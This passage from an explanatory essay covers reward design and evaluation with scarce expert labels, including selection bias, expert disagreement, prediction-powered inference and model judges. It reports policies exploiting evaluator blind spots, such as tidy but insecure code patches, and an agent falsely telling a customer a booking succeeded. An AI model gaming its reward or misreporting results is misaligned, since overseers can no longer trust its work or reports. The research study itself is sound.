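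But the method offers little protection against the engineer's blind spots, because it assumes that the chosen weights produce truly good behaviour in the training environment. If her verdicts led the outer loop to choose weights that favour tidy, insecure patches, the method would treat those weights as evidence that she wants such patches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic errors by the designer.

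Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested only small grid worlds with simulated designers, and with rewards that were weighted sums of known features. Planning for the worst case would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They suggest using the remaining uncertainty to decide which follow-up questions to ask the designer. For the coding assistant, one question might be whether a patch that stores passwords in plain text is acceptable if the code is otherwise tidy.

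## Using scarce expert judgments as the outer objective

Most of these safeguards take more of the engineer's time. Suppose the designer can get 1,000 verdicts instead of fifty. She could use them as the policy's reward, as training data for a reward model that predicts the engineer's verdicts, or as the outer objective that sets the weights on tests and style.

| Use of the labels | Labels needed | Optimisation against the engineer | Errors that reach the policy |
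|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the policy | One per training patch | Direct, but limited by the number of verdicts | Any systematic error the policy discovers |
| Training data for a reward model | Usually thousands | Direct and almost unlimited | Systematic errors, plus the reward model's own mistakes |
| Outer objective for a few weights | Hundreds | Indirect, through the proxies | Errors that go along with a proxy, plus lucky choices between settings |

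A policy trained only on expert verdicts would need 100,000 of them for a run of 100,000 patches. With 1,000, its behavior would change little, for better or worse.

A reward model can score every patch, but Gao and colleagues found that one trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons may barely beat chance. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained neural reward models for the simulated robot Hopper on an average of 5,700 comparisons per annotator. The resulting policies scored about 1,010 at best, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the true reward. Each annotator may have made far fewer than 5,700 judgments, because the researchers derived the comparisons from ratings of single clips, and 108 ratings can form more than 5,700 pairs. Whatever the number of judgments, a policy can query the finished reward model without limit,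 so it can find the model's mistakes as well as the engineer's.

The outer objective needs fewer labels because it only has to rank a few policies. With eight settings of the weights and 100 expert judgments on each, the selection limit caps the expected inflation of the winner's score at 10 percentage points, but the designer has to complete eight full training runs.

### How often experts disagree

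An expert's judgment is less useful if another expert would have decided differently. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether language models had answered clinical questions correctly. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time. Their average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

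How much experts agree depends heavily on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models, and their kappa ranged from 0.80 for "soothe" to 0.40 for "endorse". Scientists who answered multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers agreed less. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is on a similar scale, was only 0.34, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). But with three experts per question, a single answer could shift that figure a lot.

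The largest of these datasets comes from HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a specific criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Very little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others, since the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, compared with 15.8% for the criterion.

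Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance to noise that varies from case to case. That is too high, because their model has no term for the quality of each answer, so the remainder also includes real differences in quality. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, and 77% of all labels were passes. By a rough calculation from these figures, disagreement accounts for about 60% of the variance.

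If engineers disagree about patches as much as these physicians did about answers, 1,000 patches with one reader each give an approval rate with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Using the same number of labels on 500 patches with two readers each raises the standard error to 1.6 points. The designer should therefore label more patches, with one reader each, unless she wants to measure the disagreement itself.

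She can also reduce disagreement by giving reviewers more information. In HealthBench, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But these problems explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even with better task descriptions.

More labels average out disagreement, but not the blind spots that experts share, which none of these agreement figures measures.

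### A budget of 1,000 labels

Suppose the designer uses 800 verdicts as selection labels to choose the weights and keeps 200 as audit labels to check the result. She tests eight settings of the weights, using 100 selection labels for each. If all eight assistants have a true approval rate of 70%, the highest-scoring one will appear to have a rate of about 76.5%.

She can reduce this inflation by splitting the labels into two rounds. Each setting gets 50 labels in the first round, and the best two share the other 400. If those two are equally good, the higher of their scores on the second-round labels alone is inflated by only about 2 points.

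For the audit, the engineer reads 200 new patches from the winning assistant. At 70% approval, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.064,

or 6.4 percentage points. Since the audit labels played no part in choosing the weights, the audit score is not inflated, provided the designer doesn't go back and choose again because of it.

If the winner scored 76.5% in selection but its true rate is 70%, the interval from a 200-label audit will exclude 76.5% only about half the time. Showing that the new weights beat the old ones is even harder. With 100 audit labels for each assistant, the margin of error on the difference is 12.7 points, so the audit would usually miss a real improvement of five points.

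### What the same experts cannot find

In the earlier notation, the selection score of the chosen weights is V + b + e. If the same engineer audits the assistant under the same conditions, the audit score is V + b + e', where e' is new noise. The gap between the two scores is e − e', so a large gap reveals overfitting but not the evaluator error b, which cancels out.

In the earlier example with tidy code, the engineer accepted 82.5% of patches under the higher weight on style, although only 65% were sound. An audit of 200 more patches would again give about 82.5%, plus or minus 5.3 points. The two scores would agree, but both would be about 17.5 points too high.

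A slower or better-informed review can measure b. Suppose a security specialist with no time limit and the scanner's output re-examines 50 patches that the engineer has already judged. The specialist would overturn about nine approvals, which puts the engineer's error at 17.5 points, give or take 10.5. That is enough to show that the engineer overrates this assistant.

The evaluator also overrated the patches under the old weights, by 6 points, so the designer has to compare her errors under the old and new weights, not just show that the new ones exploit her. With 50 specialist reviews for each assistant, the estimated increase in her error is 11.5 points, with a margin of 12.4. With 100 for each, the margin falls to 8.8 and the increase becomes clear. If that many specialist reviews are too expensive, the designer could give up some of the 800 selection labels, since knowing the evaluator's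 bias may be more useful than getting a more precise ranking from her.

She could also wait and see which patches cause failures or need replacing within a few months. This takes too long for an outer loop but can work for an audit. It also misses some flaws, such as security holes that nobody has attacked yet.

### Stretching the labels with cheap scores

A language model could judge thousands of patches for the price of one verdict from the engineer. Its average score may be biased, but the designer can estimate the bias on the patches that the engineer also judged and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method with valid confidence intervals. For an approval rate, the estimate is

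(average cheap score on the unlabelled patches) − (average of cheap score minus verdict on the labelled patches).

If the model judge approves 80% of 20,000 unlabelled patches, and approves 6 percentage points more than the engineer does on the 200 patches she judged, the estimate of her approval rate is 80% minus 6 points, or 74%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, because subtracting the difference removes the judge's bias.

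A bad judge can add noise, though, so later versions multiply the cheap scores by a factor λ. When cheap scores are plentiful, the best λ is the covariance between verdicts and cheap scores divided by the variance of the cheap scores. The variance of the estimate is then

(1 − ρ²) · σ² / n,

where σ²/n is the variance from n verdicts alone and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the cheap scores.

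With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 1 − 0.64 = 36% of its original value. The 200 audit labels then give the precision of about 556, and the margin of error shrinks from 6.4 to 3.8 points. The designer can also start from a target margin of error and calculate how many labels to buy, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does. Here, 72 labels would match the original 6.4-point margin.

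The method works for selection too. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses a separate λ for each pair of models, because a judge that is accurate about one pair can be useless for another. In simulations, the average λ approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one. A designer comparing eight assistants could likewise fit a λ for each.

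But a correlation of 0.8 is hard to reach. If the judge and the engineer both approve 70% of patches, they have to agree on 91.6% of them to reach it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that compared model judges with experts and found a median agreement of 83%. At that level the correlation would be about 0.6, and 200 labels would be worth 310.

The required agreement rises as the assistant improves. If the judge and the expert each approve 95% of patches, a correlation of 0.8 requires 98.1% agreement. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a general version of this. If a judge's agreement with the true verdicts is no higher than the evaluated model's success rate, ρ² is at most 0.5. This rules out a correlation of 0.8 and means that the judge's scores can at most double the value of the labels. In the paper's experiments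 with yes-or-no scores, the benefit exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when the designer has enough data to train a specialised judge. For example, checking a patch may be easier than writing it if the judge can run hidden tests.

Estimating λ also uses up information. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the loss exactly. A careful version of the method splits the labels in half and uses each half to set λ for the other. For normally distributed scores, this version beats the verdicts alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.10 for 200 labels, 0.21 for 50 and 0.35 for 20. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 38% of the verdict-only variance with 200 labels and 43% with 50, so the designer loses little by estimating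 λ.

Real data can be less favourable. On a set of protein predictions with a correlation of 0.81, the careful version did better than the labels alone only with about 20 or more labels. A simpler version, which uses the same labels for both steps, gave intervals that were too narrow and, with 20 labels, contained the true value only 87% of the time.

Even when the method works perfectly, it only estimates how often the engineer would approve the assistant's patches. It reduces the estimate's margin of error but doesn't correct for her blind spots.

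### Why the labels must come from the current policy

Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. This assumption fails whenever the outer loop changes the policy and the designer keeps the old labels. In the following invented example, the outer loop has found weights that lead to patches the judge likes.

| | Old policy | New policy |
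|---|---|---|
| Judge and engineer both approve | 65.8% | 68% |
| Only the judge approves | 4.2% | 20% |
| Only the engineer approves | 4.2% | 2% |
| Neither approves | 25.8% | 10% |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.43 |

On the old policy's patches, the judge's errors in each direction cancel, so the estimated bias is zero. The judge approves 88% of the new policy's patches. If the designer corrects this figure with the old labels, she subtracts nothing and reports 88%, an apparent gain of 18 points from the outer loop. But the engineer would approve only 70% of the new patches, the same share as before.

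New labels correct the bias by showing that the judge now approves 18 points too many, but they don't restore the correlation. At a correlation of 0.43, 200 new labels combined with the judge's scores are only about as informative as 245 labels alone, so the scores have lost most of their benefit by the time the designer needs it.

The tests and the style score could also serve as automatic scores, but the policy trains on them directly, so their correlation with the verdicts will probably weaken sooner than that of a judge the policy doesn't train on. If the designer trains a judge on the engineer's verdicts, she has to correct it with different verdicts, because the method requires predictions that don't depend on the labels used to check them. She could train the judge on the selection labels and correct it with the audit labels.

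### Tuning weights to a few rankings

All of this assumes that the designer trains a policy for every setting she wants to judge. She could instead ask whether a set of weights ranks existing behaviour the way an expert does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of one episode. The score looks at pairs of trajectories that the expert has ranked and compares her preference with the order of their returns:

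(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that have the same order under the expert's judgments and the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only under the expert's judgments. When there are no ties, the score is Kendall's τ.

In one of their examples, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so this reward ranks it above a parked car, while most people would rank it below. The reward orders the other five of the six pairs among these four options correctly, so its score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

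Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on the food-and-water grid, where rankings of 12 trajectories gave nearly the same information as rankings of 1,200. Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no human error. The researchers warn that the score can mislead a designer if an expert's stated preferences differ from what she believes.

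The 2026 study used real human preferences and a harder task, Lunar Lander, in which an agent has to land a spacecraft between two flags. Eight weights determine the agent's reward. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips, and eleven other practitioners then tuned the weights by hand. The six who saw the alignment score produced agents that landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five who saw only the returns for each pair. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

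Muslimani and colleagues also learned the eight weights automatically. Their method, Soft-TAC, maximises the average of

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, y is 1 if the expert prefers the first clip and −1 if she prefers the second, and α sets how sharply the function responds. A standard loss for learning from preferences keeps pushing hard on comparisons that the weights cannot fit. The tanh flattens out, so Soft-TAC largely ignores them.

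With the 148 comparisons, agents trained using Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for those trained using the standard loss, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents trained on the environment's own reward, which is also a weighted sum of eight features, landed on the pad 100% of the time. So 148 labels were enough to find useful weights but not the best ones.

One likely reason is that the clips came from agents trained with other rewards. Weights can rank old clips correctly and still lead a new policy to behave in a way that none of the clips showed. An outer loop that trains the policy and evaluates its behavior would reveal the failures. The designer could combine the two methods by using rankings to discard most settings without training a policy for each, and saving her verdicts for policies trained with the few that remain.

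Soft-TAC's robustness proof covers disagreement among experts but not errors that most of them share. As α grows, wrong labels do not change which weights are best, as long as each comparison is more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly. If experts usually prefer the worse of two clips, for instance because it looks smoother, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Judging rubrics learned from real outcomes

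Labels can also improve the judge. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used real outcomes to rewrite the instructions that a language-model judge follows. Their system, RubricForge, works as follows:

1. A language model judges a small batch of agent trajectories with the current rubric.
2. A program checks each verdict against the real outcome, such as whether the database shows the booking that the customer wanted.
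3. The language model reads the cases it got wrong and rewrites the rubric to focus on evidence visible in the trajectory.
4. The system keeps the rubric that agrees best with the outcomes in a validation set.

For a set of customer-service tasks, Quinn and colleagues used 85 trajectories to write the rubric and 26 to select it. They then compared it with the original generic rubric on 62 other trajectories, 52 of which were failures. A judge using the generic rubric passed nine of the failures, and one using the new rubric passed six. In one of the three additional failures caught with the new rubric, the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, although the booking system had returned an error about the payment.

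False passes fell from nine to six, a reduction of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. Overall agreement with the outcomes rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, which was not statistically significant. Each judge recognised only two of the ten successes, and a judge that failed every trajectory would have agreed with the outcomes 83.9% of the time. On a second set of tasks, which involved online shopping, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

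The judge was a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A stronger judge might gain more from the method or might not need it. The method is promising because its labels were outcomes taken from the database record, which the agent's confident summary doesn't affect. That summary can mislead an expert in the same way it misleads the judge.

Quinn and colleagues argue that basing the rubric on outcomes helps it resist Goodhart effects, but they didn't test this by training a policy against it. An outer loop could still find weights that produce trajectories that satisfy every line of the rubric but fail, so the designer would need fresh outcomes from each new policy to keep the rubric up to date.

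### Replacing the expert with a model judge

A designer might go further and replace the experts in the outer loop with a model judge, and considerable evidence supports doing so. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models matched the original expert panels' scores better than a second human panel did, although the second panel scored only 30 cases. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. A model judge also applies the same standard all day and can score every candidate on thousands of patches, which removes nearly all the noise from a small sample.

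Some of these comparisons make the judge look better than it is. *What Users Cannot See* explains that averaging several experts' judgments reduces individual variation, so a judge can agree with the average more closely than the experts agree with each other without being better than they are. Agreement also depends on which reference is used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

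A judge can also rate some criteria well and others poorly. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model judges with clinicians in which even the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the judges into a jury helped only a little. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. In the coding assistant's case, a judge that rates readability as the engineer does might still be useless for rating security.

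A judge used in an outer loop must meet two further requirements. The first is that it must rank good policies correctly, and a judge that is weaker than the policies can rank them backwards. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, which are right 70% of the time. Model A is right on the same questions and on another 10% of the total. Model B is right on all of those and on a further 10%. Model A matches the judge on 90% of questions, because both are right on 70% and both are wrong on 20%. Model B matches it on only 80%, so the judge ranks A higher. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal happens whenever every model is right wherever the judge is. They also calculated that, without further assumptions, a judge must agree with the truth more than 99% of the time to reliably rank models whose scores differ by two points.

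The judge also has to stay accurate on unusual work, because the outer loop will produce some. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the judges in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. The vision-language judge in the robot study was least accurate on the best policies.

Plentiful judgments also remove the limit that scarcity placed on optimisation. With 800 verdicts from the engineer, the designer can compare only a handful of settings, so the outer loop has few chances to find the engineer's blind spots. With a million scores from a model judge, the designer could tune thousands of weights, and noise would no longer hide the small gains that come from exploiting the judge.

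A model judge is therefore much safer as the source of automatic scores in prediction-powered inference than as the outer objective. The designer can use it to discard the obviously bad settings, then have the engineer judge fresh patches from each remaining policy and use those verdicts to correct the model's scores. If the correction grows from one round to the next, the outer loop has probably started to exploit errors in the model's scores, and the designer should stop tuning until she has read some of the patches where those scores differ from the engineer's verdicts.
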